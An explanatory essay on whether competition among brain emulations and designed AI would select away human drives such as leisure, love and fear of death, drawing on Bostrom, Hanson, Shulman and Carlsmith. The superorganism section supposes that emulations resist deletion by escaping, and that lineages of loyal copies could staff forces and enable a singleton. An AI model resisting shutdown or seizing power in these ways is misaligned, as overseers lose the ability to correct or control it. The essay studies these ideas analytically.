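# Competition between human-derived and machine intelligence, and which drives would survive it

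## Drives, selection and the kinds of mind in competition

If many human-derived and machine intelligences compete for computing hardware, energy and money over a long time, some kinds will multiply and others will dwindle, and the kinds that multiply may or may not want what people want. In the simplest case, two minds do the same work equally well, but one also wants friends and rest. An owner, or the minds themselves, can copy either one. The question is which will be more common after a thousand rounds of copying.

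Under certain assumptions, a mind that only wants to work would outcompete one that also wants other things, such as leisure. The assumptions concern how much time and resources the extra wants take up, how faithfully copying preserves them, and whether the mind that has them also does the work.

### Intrinsic and instrumental drives

An intrinsic drive is a tendency to want something for its own sake, such as company, novelty or survival. An instrumental drive is a tendency to pursue something only because it helps to reach another goal. The two can produce the same behaviour for a long time. A trader who likes people and one who only needs allies both keep up their friendships, but once enforceable contracts make allies unnecessary, the second lets the friendships lapse. Similarly, an agent that dreads its own end has a reason to resist any shutdown, while one that keeps itself running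 only to finish a job has no reason to object if a copy will finish it.

Humans have many intrinsic drives. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) lists humour, love, game-playing, dancing, friendship and parenting among the activities that people enjoy for their own sake. The dispositions behind these activities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help in a different environment. They are also distinct from a desire for offspring as such. Bostrom notes that people who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best by donating sperm or eggs, yet most people feel no great urge to do so. Past selection gave people a desire for sex and for raising children, which for most of history was enough to lead them to reproduce.

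An intrinsic drive can also produce useful behaviour with little computation. A curious agent, for example, explores without working out each time whether exploring is worthwhile. So whether an intrinsic drive puts an agent at a disadvantage depends on the environment.

### Human-derived and machine minds

Human-derived intelligence, in the strict sense, is a mind that takes its structure from humans. The clearest case is an emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. It is also called an "upload" or an "em", a term from the economist Robin Hanson, who worked out what a labour market full of such copies would look like. An emulation would have that person's drives, whether or not they were useful for its job. Machine intelligence is a mind that someone designs or trains without copying a human brain, and its drives are whatever that design or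 training produced. A language model trained on human writing is human-derived only in a weaker sense, because it learned from what people wrote rather than from a copy of their brains.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so by implementing the same internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. Similarly, a model can write convincingly about missing its friends, but this doesn't show whether it has a drive that would lead it to give something up to see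 them.

As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. The best complete wiring maps are of fruit flies. A 2024 map covers a female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and one published in September 2026 covers a male's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems said it had connected an emulated fly brain to a simulated body and planned to do the same for a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

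The brain model behind that announcement dates from 2024 and contains less of the fly than the word "emulation" suggests. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts come from the map. Another model predicted which chemical each synapse uses, and the modellers gave every neuron the same threshold and time constants. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it does in the living insect. Experiments on live flies confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others. After hobbyists had used the newer map to play video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Zanichelli and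 colleagues add that brain models still mostly omit neuromodulators, which matter to the study of drives because they shift a nervous system between states such as hunger and alertness.

The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged at the level of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and they have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A Stanford team wants to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training an AI model on some 14,000 hours of scans from about 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Under the definitions above, that would be a simulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by a researcher who spent a year on the subject, puts the first running human brain emulation a few decades away, so claims about how emulations would fare in competition are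 about minds that do not exist yet.

### When selection happens

Selection is the process by which heritable traits that raise an agent's rate of survival or copying become more common. Fitness is the rate at which a type of agent leaves copies or successors in a given environment. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the requirements to three conditions:

- Variation: the agents differ in the trait.
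- Heredity: successors resemble the agents they came from.
- Differences in reproduction: agents with different versions of the trait leave different numbers of successors.

These conditions don't depend on genes, so Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, can apply them to commercial AI. Heredity requires only that each version resemble the last, so a developer who trains a new model from scratch but reuses the old data and architecture meets the condition. A stricter wording, which Hendrycks takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, also requires the trait itself to help cause the extra successors. This requirement isn't met if sociable minds spread only because they happen to come from the firm with the lowest prices.

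The Price equation, after the population geneticist George Price, puts the conditions into one line:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z_i$ is the amount of the trait in agent $i$, for instance the hours of rest it wants per day, and $\bar z$ is the population average. The left side, $\Delta \bar z$, is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Agent $i$ leaves $w_i$ successors, and $\bar w$ is the average number of successors. The first term represents selection. Its covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)$, is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the two have no linear relation. In the second term, $\Delta z_i$ is the difference in the trait between agent $i$ and its successors, and $\mathrm{E}$ is an average in which agents with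 more successors count for more. This term includes all changes in transmission, such as copying errors, editing and learning.

Because the equation is a theorem that holds for any population of ancestors and descendants, it predicts little by itself. A forecaster has to supply the covariance for every generation.

If minds are copied exactly, every $\Delta z_i$ is zero and the second term disappears, but selection still acts on the differences that were there at the start. If all agents share a trait to the same degree, the covariance is zero however much the trait reduces fitness. For example, if every mind wants eight hours of rest a day and every copy is exact, the average stays at eight hours indefinitely, even though a mind that worked around the clock would get 50% more done.

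Much therefore depends on whether a less needy variant ever appears. Bostrom regards random copying errors as the smaller problem, because error-correcting codes could make them negligible and a computer could check each upload against the original before running it. But new variants also arise when minds swap modules, add capacities, grow up, or pick up new ideas. The first generation would also vary from the start. Bostrom thinks some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if that helped them multiply. A society could ban all such experiments, though he thinks the resulting static world would be undesirable in itself.

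### A one-point advantage

Let the work-only type start at 1% of the population and the sociable type at 99%. The sociable type exactly replaces itself each generation, while the work-only type grows by 1%. Set $z = 1$ for a work-only agent and $z = 0$ for a sociable one, so that the average of $z$ is the work-only share $p$. With exact copying the Price equation becomes

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(w_{\text{work}} - w_{\text{social}})}{\bar w}$$

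The ratio between the two types starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation. It reaches 1 to 1 when $1.01^n = 99$, which gives $n = \ln 99 / \ln 1.01$, or about 460 generations.

| Generations | Work-only share | Time at 25 years each | Time at one day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 2,500 years | about 3 months |
| 460 | 50% | 11,500 years | about 15 months |
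| 700 | 91% | 17,500 years | about 23 months |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 25,000 years | 2.7 years |

The share changes slowly at first because the factor $p(1-p)$ is small when one type is rare. It changes by about a hundredth of a percentage point in the first generation, compared with a quarter of a point per generation when it is near half. Even a type that begins as one agent in a million reaches half in about 1,390 generations, only three times as long.

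The last two columns show why writers worry about software more than about people. A newborn takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity, while a copy of an upload is an adult at once, and Bostrom says an upload population could double in days or less. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. These are upper limits on the speed of selection, because a round of copying counts as a generation of selection only if the differences between the types affected which ones were copied. Selection cannot act on a thousand copies that sit idle on a disk.

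The one-point gap is also an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. It could be larger or zero, or it could favor the type that wants company, if company makes minds better at their work. Imperfect transmission can also cancel the work-only type's advantage if changes are biased toward a taste for company, for as long as that bias lasts. If half a percent of the work-only type's copies acquire the taste each generation, through learning or editing, the two types settle at nearly equal shares. At a rate of one percent, the work-only type dies out.

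### What it means to lose

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued, which talk of "humans losing" tends to conflate. When parents hire a night guard, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and their sleeping children are what they value. In many jobs today the three are closely linked, because people work to look after themselves. Carlsmith expects biological humans to be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work once technology has matured. He thinks this leaves open what happens to human values, since AI systems could earn and defend on people's behalf and hand over the proceeds. He offers this picture with many reservations, and it assumes that somebody has already got AI systems to act on human values.

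"Humans lose their jobs" and "human values lose" are therefore separate claims, and either could be true without the other. The second could be true without the first in an economy of emulations where selection has favoured those who want nothing except work. All the labour would still be human-derived, but little of what people care about would remain.

The distinction also changes the opening example if the sociable mind stops working and hires the work-only mind instead. Its evenings with friends then no longer reduce output. But they still cost money that a rival could spend on more copies, so the sociable mind may remain at a disadvantage.

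"Outcompeted" also has two senses, which Bostrom distinguishes for "eudaemonic" agents, his term for agents that keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake. They might run out of resources and go extinct, or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but with a shrinking share of the population and the wealth.

The same one-point advantage can leave the number of sociable minds unchanged or drive them toward extinction, depending on whether the total population can grow. Suppose that out of a million minds, 990,000 are sociable and 10,000 only work. If the population has room to grow, after a thousand generations there are still 990,000 sociable minds, alongside some 210 million that only work. If the hardware can never run more than a million minds at once, about 4,700 sociable minds remain by then, and the expected number drops below one after roughly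 1,850 generations.

Bostrom doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property forever. Even if it could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because the growing type takes up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have put to better use. But if eudaemonic agents would never have reached those resources, they lose nothing when their share falls. Bostrom similarly allows that non-eudaemonic agents could be a net benefit if they enlarged total resources by enough, and he names property-owning robots without sentience as a theoretical case.

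## Copied human minds in a labour market

The one-point advantage of the work-only type was an arbitrary number. Robin Hanson tried to work out what the pressures would be in an economy of emulations, first in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and then at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016). Both works argue from standard economics about a technology that doesn't exist, and in the book's *Introduction* Hanson calls his conclusions "educated and often weak guesses".

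### How copying lowers wages

Hanson assumes that designing intelligence from scratch is very hard. In his scenario, neuroscientists learn to model synapses and cells accurately while still having little idea how a whole brain thinks. They can then scan a brain, rebuild it piece by piece in a computer, and get a working mind that nobody understands. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which requires knowing the programming language but not how the program works.

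His main example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her spouse, her job and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. But the copy could earn a lawyer's wages, so she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living. It might even borrow the price of its own hardware and still be glad to exist. She and her copies keep accepting such offers until wages fall to the lowest that any of them would work for. Other lawyers can't protect their income by refusing to copy themselves, because a few willing lawyers who can't collude are enough to bring down everyone's wages. A large fraction of contract lawyers end up as copies of one person.

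In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gave the resulting wage as a sum of three parts. In symbols:

$$w \approx h + \frac{T}{N} + m$$

Here $h$ is the cost of the hardware that runs one copy, $T$ is the cost of training the original, $N$ is the number of copies that share this cost, and $m$ is the margin needed to attract two competitors. If training takes twenty years of running time and a million copies share the cost, each has to recover only about ten minutes' worth of running costs, so skill stops earning a premium. Hanson points out, in a passage of the book reprinted by Econlib, that even the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any other kind. The argument holds only if enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and they don't organise to avoid competing with each other.

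Once the market contains scans of about 1,000 people and about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to lie within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. A typical emulation runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and the economy doubles roughly every month. At that speed a month feels like 83 years, so the workers experience growth of less than 1% a year. The whole era may last only a year or two by the calendar, or one to two thousand years for the workers.

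The emulated workers can barely pay for their own existence, though they live in comfortable virtual surroundings without hunger or illness. Biological humans earn no wages. Hanson expects most of them to live well on investments in the emulation economy, because their total wealth grows quickly even as their share of the world's wealth falls. This helps only people with something to invest, and he told Gizmodo that most humans would need assets other than their ability to work.

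### Selection among existing people

Hanson expects that competition will make most emulations copies of the thousand people best suited to the work, about one in eight million of those alive today. He describes them as workaholics at the level of Olympic medalists, billionaires or heads of state.

This kind of selection works mainly on existing differences between people. A few people leave millions or billions of copies, and almost everyone else leaves none. New dispositions appear slowly, because engineers can copy a brain long before they know how to redesign it. Hanson assumes they can make only a limited set of tweaks, so he expects nearly all emulations to stay near the range of human variation. Inclinations toward things like art, sex or parenting may weaken, but he thinks emulations are unlikely to lose a major human capacity. The most entrenched features last longest. These support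 social interaction, embody standards that everyone shares, or are common to most mammals.

In 1994 Hanson argued that selection would favour whatever values bring a family of copies the highest long-term return on its money. People who dislike copying themselves would lose ground, and so eventually would people who make copies just because they like having them, although they would multiply for a while. Leisure counts as an investment, so it would survive as far as it pays for itself, while "frills" that add nothing to productivity would disappear. Investors would speed up the process by lending to capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay.

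For individual drives, the article and the book together give roughly this picture:

| Drive | What Hanson expects | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Stays strong, mainly within work teams | Social abilities are deeply entrenched, and employers copy whole teams together |
| Work | Grows, to perhaps 12 hours per subjective day | People who love their jobs win the competition for jobs |
| Leisure | Shrinks but doesn't vanish | Wages barely cover hardware, though some rest raises output |
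| Sex and romance | Sexual desire may weaken, but pair-bonds probably persist | Emulations don't need sex to reproduce, and productive people tend to be married |
| Raising children | Children are rare, though the wish for them is hard to remove | Copying a trained adult is far cheaper |
| Avoiding one's own end | Much weaker for any single copy; fear of "mind theft" is stronger | Copies that accept an end can do more profitable work |

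The change in attitudes to death has the largest economic effect. An emulation can split off what Hanson calls a "spur", a copy that works for a few hours at most and then ends or retires to a far slower speed. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, and he expects most emulations at any moment to be spurs. Someone who sees a spur's end as death will avoid making spurs, but someone who compares it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, as Hanson did in 1994, will make them freely. If the savings all went into further copies, a type that multiplied twice as fast as its rivals would rise from 1% of the population to half in seven rounds of copying, compared with 460 rounds if it multiplied only 1% faster.

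Spurs can also reduce the working time lost to a taste for leisure. Suppose an emulation takes four hours off and then splits into a hundred workers, each of whom works for eight hours and ends. The hardware has spent 800 hours on work and four on rest, yet every worker remembers a free evening. Hanson similarly writes that most emulations remember much recent leisure even though they work hard and will end or retire soon. So the wish for rest, which gave the work-only mind its advantage in the earlier example, may take almost no working time from a copied mind, provided that mind doesn't also dread its own end.

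Bryan Caplan, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib (2016), thinks such strict selection would leave much less of human nature. He asks why employers who can pick a tiny sample of humanity wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In another Econlib post (2016), he concludes that emulations would differ only modestly from designed AI in practice, and that talk of their love lives is silly. In a later Econlib post (2016), he adds that humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. Because he expects most people to feel little sympathy for emulations, he thinks a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves.

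Hanson argues that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. This gives owners little reason to enslave emulations, but it doesn't stop them from choosing docile minds. On personality, he relies on the traits of productive people today, who tend to be married, religious, extraverted and agreeable. That is evidence against Caplan's picture, but it comes from people who have to look after their health and keep a career going for decades. Marriage may help them do this but do nothing for a "spur", a copy that exists for an hour. Hanson's case is stronger for the long-lived emulations from which spurs split off, and for jobs that depend on getting along with colleagues.

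### Copies that sacrifice themselves for the group

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, takes emulations' willingness to end their own existence much further. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, and argues that such groups would outcompete individuals who care mainly about themselves.

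Part of the advantage arises because human performance varies. People get tired, bored and distracted, and they sleep. A superorganism could save an emulation's state when it is most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour, but an emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape rather than accept deletion.

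He expects larger gains from training experiments. A superorganism could teach a million copies of one mind in different ways, use those that learned best as templates for the next round, and delete the rest. It could also test changes to the emulation software this way, even though most changes would probably leave the subjects impaired or mentally ill. Deleting copies after a short time would also make them easier to trust, because they would have no time to develop new loyalties as their experiences diverged.

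All of this could happen with values that some people already hold. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives may not mind being replaced by a recent copy. Someone else might regard deletion as death and still accept it, as a soldier accepts death for a country. Even an emulation that cares only about its own future copies has a reason to make them loyal to one another. If A creates B and C and cares about both equally, B and C will best serve A's wishes if they also care equally about each other.

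In a market where wages barely cover hardware, a modest gain in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for computers, and the others then can't afford to run. A government could forbid this, but with economies doubling every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms might soon overtake the rest. Shulman also imagines a war between two powers in which a first strike destroys the enemy completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could use the spoils to rebuild its hardware, restore its population from saved copies, and treat the loss as no worse than everyday deletion.

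In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that most of these gains don't require shared values. Strangers already cooperate through property rights, contracts and trade, and an emulation can agree to the terms of its life, including when it will end, before anyone creates it. He also thinks shared values are hard to maintain. If every worker is a brief copy of one central mind, what the copies learn in different jobs is hard to combine, and the mind that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Species and firms have faced the same trade-off, and the successful ones tend to have strong loyalty in small units and much less in large ones. Hanson grants that many copies of one intensely trained worker would coordinate a bit better than strangers do.

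His point about learning seems right for jobs that take years to master. Shulman's method allows new snapshots after a copy has learned something, so a superorganism could keep a library of specialists. But the copies with long and separate histories are the most likely to have drifted in their values. Contracts, however, are little help in the war example, where no court has authority over both sides. That example also depends heavily on its assumptions, especially the assumption that a first strike never fails.

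The two agree more about the fear of death than the exchange suggests. Both expect selection to favour emulations that don't mind ending, but they disagree about whether devotion to a group takes the place of self-concern. Which group that would be matters a great deal for human values. Shulman thinks superorganisms could staff an army or police force with copies of known and unchanging loyalty, which would make a singleton easier to create. A singleton might stop the competition before it removed everything people care about, or it might impose bad values permanently.

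### Designed minds in the same market

Little in Shulman's argument depends on the minds being human. In a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied it to intelligent programs in general. A designed program may even start with an advantage over a copied human mind, since it has no fear of deletion unless its training gives it one.

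The wage formula also shows when emulations would lose their jobs altogether. They cannot exist on less than $h$, so they cannot compete with a designed system that does the same work for less than that. In 1994 Hanson accepted that the upload era would end once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs, or once people learned to modify brains substantially. In the book he expects the emulation economy to double many times before that happens.

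He has since argued that human-like minds could keep some jobs even after designed software matures. Human minds are now at a disadvantage, he says, because their biological hardware hardly improves while computers get better every year. Emulations would run on the same computers as other software. Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen* predicts that cheap emulations would at first win back many jobs that humans had recently lost to software. After that, mental work would be too varied for any one kind of mind to take all of it. Asphalt replaced gravel almost completely on busy roads because it was better nearly everywhere, but people still walk even though cars and trains have taken over most transport.

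Hanson calls a task "tangled" if it depends on many other tasks and needs close coordination with them. Management, negotiation and strategy are much more tangled than monitoring a machine. In Overcoming Bias' *A Tangled Task Future*, he argues that automation starts with the least tangled work because the modules of artificial software don't fit together very well. Evolution had room for only a limited number of tools in a brain but a very long time to connect them. Human minds are also a legacy system, like old software that a company keeps because everything else depends on it. Languages, laws and firms have adapted to human brains, so replacing the brains would mean rebuilding much else.

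Hanson, in *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, also reports two polls of his Twitter followers from August 2017. Only about a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds of software that people write now. Most of those who expected it to lose had in mind kinds that nobody has invented yet. Hanson takes this to mean that people believe in change generally and have no specific reason to think human-like minds are inferior. Polls of one economist's followers are weak evidence about the distant future, and the belief that the huge space of possible software contains better designs may well be correct. But if it is, those designs would also threaten today's designed systems.

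A reader who commented on that post thought employers would want only parts of a human mind. An emulated programmer wouldn't need sexual desire or a wish for glory, and an emulated help-line worker wouldn't need the capacity to take offence. Because computing power is scarce, cutting whatever a job doesn't need would save money, and Bostrom extends this reasoning to minds split into separate modules. Hanson replies in the book that nobody will understand brains well enough to make such cuts for a long time, but this protects human drives only until someone does. His argument from integration also protects them less than it seems to, because the value it describes comes from how a brain combines attention, memory, language and judgement. Sociability may be part of that combination, since tangled work involves other people, but a love of children and a dislike of dying are not obviously needed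 for it.

### Which technology comes first

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) found that the most uncertain assumptions in Hanson's book concern how hard it is to understand human-level intelligence. If researchers work out how intelligence operates before they can scan a brain, or soon afterwards, there is no long period when copying is the only way to get a capable mind. Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, makes the related point that emulation is "not a stable resting point". Hanson's own numbers give this some support, since an emulated AI researcher running at a thousand times human speed does a thousand years of work in one calendar year.

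The book assumes that when emulations arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities. Hanson based this on past rates of progress, and in a talk about the book he described asking AI researchers how far their field had come in twenty years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), he still put human-level AI at least a century away.

Events since 2016 have gone against the assumption. Companies now sell language models that write software, answer customers and draft contracts. Drafting contracts was part of the job of Hanson's uploaded lawyer, and in a 1994 footnote he suggested that the computers of the time might be fast enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer, so that only the software was missing. Brain emulation has got as far as simplified models of a fly's brain, and Asimov Press estimates that the first human emulation is still decades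 away. Nobody can say exactly when AI passes "halfway to human level", because there is no agreed measure of it. But for the book's order of events to hold, AI would have to stall soon and stay stalled until brain scanning caught up.

Hanson's later position doesn't depend on that order. In the book he gave at least a 5% chance that his analysis would be a useful guide to the future, and in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he raised this to 80%. He argues there that the scenario would still be relevant if emulations collected only 10% of world income soon after their arrival. It would not be relevant if one team found a few key insights and quickly built a system that did nearly all mental work better than anything else. He calls that idea "pretty crazy", because innovation in computer science has usually come in small steps.

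The evidence so far is mixed. Several companies have released models of similar ability within months of each other, which fits his view that no single team will suddenly pull ahead. But one language model can translate, program and explain a legal clause, which looks less like the slow collection of many specific tools that he described. The evidence for his predicted order of automation is also mixed. He counted communicating, interpreting and advising among the more tangled tasks, and equipment repair among the less tangled ones, yet language models have improved quickly at conversational work while people still do most repairs. However, a model that drafts good advice hasn't taken over an adviser's whole job, with its clients and responsibilities.

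The legacy argument would also be weaker if emulations arrived late. If designed AI does most office work for decades before anyone emulates a person, firms and tools will have adapted to AI by then. Emulations would still have some advantage in work that depends on human language and law. But human drives survive in Hanson's scenario largely because brains can be copied long before anyone can redesign them. That gap might be short with advanced AI, which would probably help neuroscientists understand the brain as well as scan it.

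## Minds that lose consciousness or leisure to efficiency

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes two futures that could follow once people can redesign minds as well as copy them. In both, technology keeps advancing while everything people value disappears. In one, minds outsource more and more of their thinking until no conscious mind is left. In the other, they stay conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake.

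He doesn't predict either outcome, and he offers an argument without experiments or simulations. He wants to undermine what he calls the "Panglossian view", that evolution will go on producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He points out that we would see the same record even if such success were extremely rare, because planets where life died out early have no one to observe them.

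A process that reliably produces more capable creatures may still be bad for the ones it has already produced. In Forethought's interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith illustrates this with fish. Suppose small fish gave rise to middle-sized fish, which ate them, and the middle-sized fish are now wondering whether to create big fish. The process has gone well for the middle-sized fish so far, but they would be wise not to continue it.

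### The mindless outsourcers

The first future starts with uploads who copy themselves. Neuroscience then advances until engineers can isolate a single faculty of one mind, such as arithmetic, and connect it to the faculties of others. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and this pushes the market toward standardisation.

An upload that needs to do its accounts no longer has to know arithmetic, because it can rent time on an arithmetic module. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking. Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables because they enjoy it, even though it costs more. Over time, these uploads lose ground to those that outsource. For an upload that outsources, each purchase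 makes sense, but after the last one little may be left of it except a list of goals and some assets that a module manages.

This world could contain structures more intricate than anything today, yet Bostrom calls it, in a sense, uninhabited. He compares it to a world of companies without people. We generally value companies only for what they do for human beings, and we close them without regret when they do nothing for anyone. He objects only to the machines feeling nothing, not to their replacing biological humans. He later called such a society "a Disneyland with no children" in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

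The scenario rests on the empirical premise that separate modules work better than whole minds, which Bostrom admits could be false. A maths module might only work well with the language module it developed with, and both might need a particular executive module, so the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. Economists ask a similar question about firms, which buy a service from outside when that costs less than organising it themselves. Hanson's argument about tangled tasks is a reason to think integration is valuable. But Bostrom replies that human minds may be the best arrangement only under the limits of human neurons. The best arrangement could be very different if anyone could copy modules and fast links connected parts of different brains. Nobody has ever extracted a working module from a human mind, so there is no direct evidence either way.

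The blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar end without any uploads in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016). Banks run by algorithms lend to companies run by algorithms, whose customers are other such companies. They open mines, build factories and perhaps settle other planets, and the economy keeps growing although nobody benefits from it. This outcome depends crucially on who owns the companies, because if people still own them and spend the dividends, somebody does benefit, however few people work there.

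### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second future, the activities that people enjoy for their own sake, such as games, friendship and parenting, no longer help minds survive or copy themselves. This could happen without anyone losing consciousness. The fittest mind might be one that does repetitive work all day to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Carlsmith compares this to holidays, which a company would stop giving if it could replace its staff with digital minds that needed none. The fear is that the same thing happens to love, beauty and joy. These may go together with success in ordinary conditions but not under extreme selection. Similarly, students who study more generally get better marks, but the student with the best mark is seldom the one who studied most.

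Minds that can edit themselves might also give up leisure in small steps. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala describes someone who adjusts their brain on a bad day to feel slightly better, after which a further adjustment no longer seems so strange. He has in mind people who end up permanently satisfied and do almost nothing. Such people would lose a competition for resources, but someone who used the same method to dislike work a little less each time would become more competitive.

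Pleasure, at least, might survive in a working mind. Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017) reprints a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom considers it quite possible that humans are most productive in most jobs when they feel "joyful eagerness". If so, an economy of emulations could be close to paradise. This fits Hanson's expectation that people who love their jobs will win the competition for jobs. Such an economy might still lose friendship and play, however, and the argument applies only to minds that work as human minds do. A designed mind might pursue its goals just as hard without feeling anything. Nobody can yet test which moods make copied minds productive.

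### An evolutionary disequilibrium

People today have leisure partly because their desires don't match their circumstances. Bostrom calls this mismatch an evolutionary disequilibrium. Human dispositions evolved in an earlier environment and don't maximise the number of descendants in the present one. Couples in rich countries, for example, often have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society froze in their present state, he expects preferences would adapt. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong aversion to birth control, or a culture that favours large families might spread first. He cites the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average in a 1953 study.

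Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. This disequilibrium has lasted for two centuries, partly because people have limited interest in having children and need time to raise them. Copying uploads removes the delay of raising children. Bostrom concludes that a government couldn't both guarantee every upload a minimum income and allow unlimited copying, because the scheme would go bankrupt even if the economy grew extremely fast.

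Settling space would not solve the problem. If settlers spread in all directions at the speed of light $c$, then after $t$ years they hold a sphere of volume

$$V(t) = \frac{4}{3}\pi (ct)^3$$

The volume they add each year is proportional to $t^2$, the rate Bostrom gives. A population that doubles every $d$ years grows as $2^{t/d}$, so resources per mind are proportional to $t^3/2^{t/d}$, which eventually falls toward zero for any fixed doubling time.

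As an example, suppose that resources lie evenly through space and that the population doubles every 25 years, which is slow for software. Take year 100 as the starting point:

| Year | Settled volume | Population | Resources per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 8 | 16 | 1/2 |
| 300 | 27 | 256 | about 1/9 |
| 500 | 125 | 65,536 | about 1/520 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 69 billion | about 1/69,000,000 |

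If copying doubled the number of minds only every 100 years, resources per mind would first rise about eightfold, peaking around year 430, and would stay above their starting level until about year 1,160.

Minds that copy themselves quickly would soon use up any spare hardware. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith estimates very roughly that one H100, a chip used in data centres, does about as much computation as a human brain, and he mentions an estimate that the equivalent of about four million such chips are installed. If each chip could run one upload, which may be optimistic, a single upload whose copies doubled in number every week would fill them all in 22 weeks. Ten times as much hardware would last only three or four weeks longer. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so no settler could reach it before the hardware was full.

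The available hardware limits the number of copies, so copying would slow once incomes had fallen to near subsistence, as in Hanson's labour market. The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain that someone would want to copy themselves without limit and that nobody would stop them. Low income also removes leisure only if some minds can do without it.

### Play and art as costly signals

Our ancestors were already doing many seemingly useless things in the Pleistocene, so the disequilibrium doesn't explain all such behaviour. One explanation is that it shows a quality that others can't easily observe. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail and survive, so a peahen that prefers big tails tends to get a healthy mate. Similarly, a witty poem is evidence of intelligence, and a lavish party of wealth. If future minds also need to impress partners or rivals, play and art might survive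 for this reason, and perhaps consciousness would too.

A signal of this kind works when the benefit $b$ of being believed lies between two costs:

$$c_{\text{good}} < b < c_{\text{poor}}$$

The display is worth more than the resources an agent with the quality uses to produce it ($c_{\text{good}}$), but less than the resources an agent without the quality would need ($c_{\text{poor}}$).

Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. One is that much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, while uploads reproduce by copying. But uploads would still have allies to attract and rivals to deter. States don't reproduce sexually either, yet Bostrom himself quotes an author who counts the Moon landings among contests for prestige.

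He also expects ways of proving one's qualities that use fewer resources. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive suits, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly. If an honest agent can pass an audit using fewer resources than $c_{\text{good}}$, it has no reason to put on the display. This seems the most serious of the three objections for software, since an auditor can copy a program and examine it at leisure. But an auditor could have a mind's code and still not understand the mind. Carlsmith hopes that researchers will learn to tell whether an AI system is reporting what it believes, and he describes this as work still to be done. How well auditing will work is also an open empirical question.

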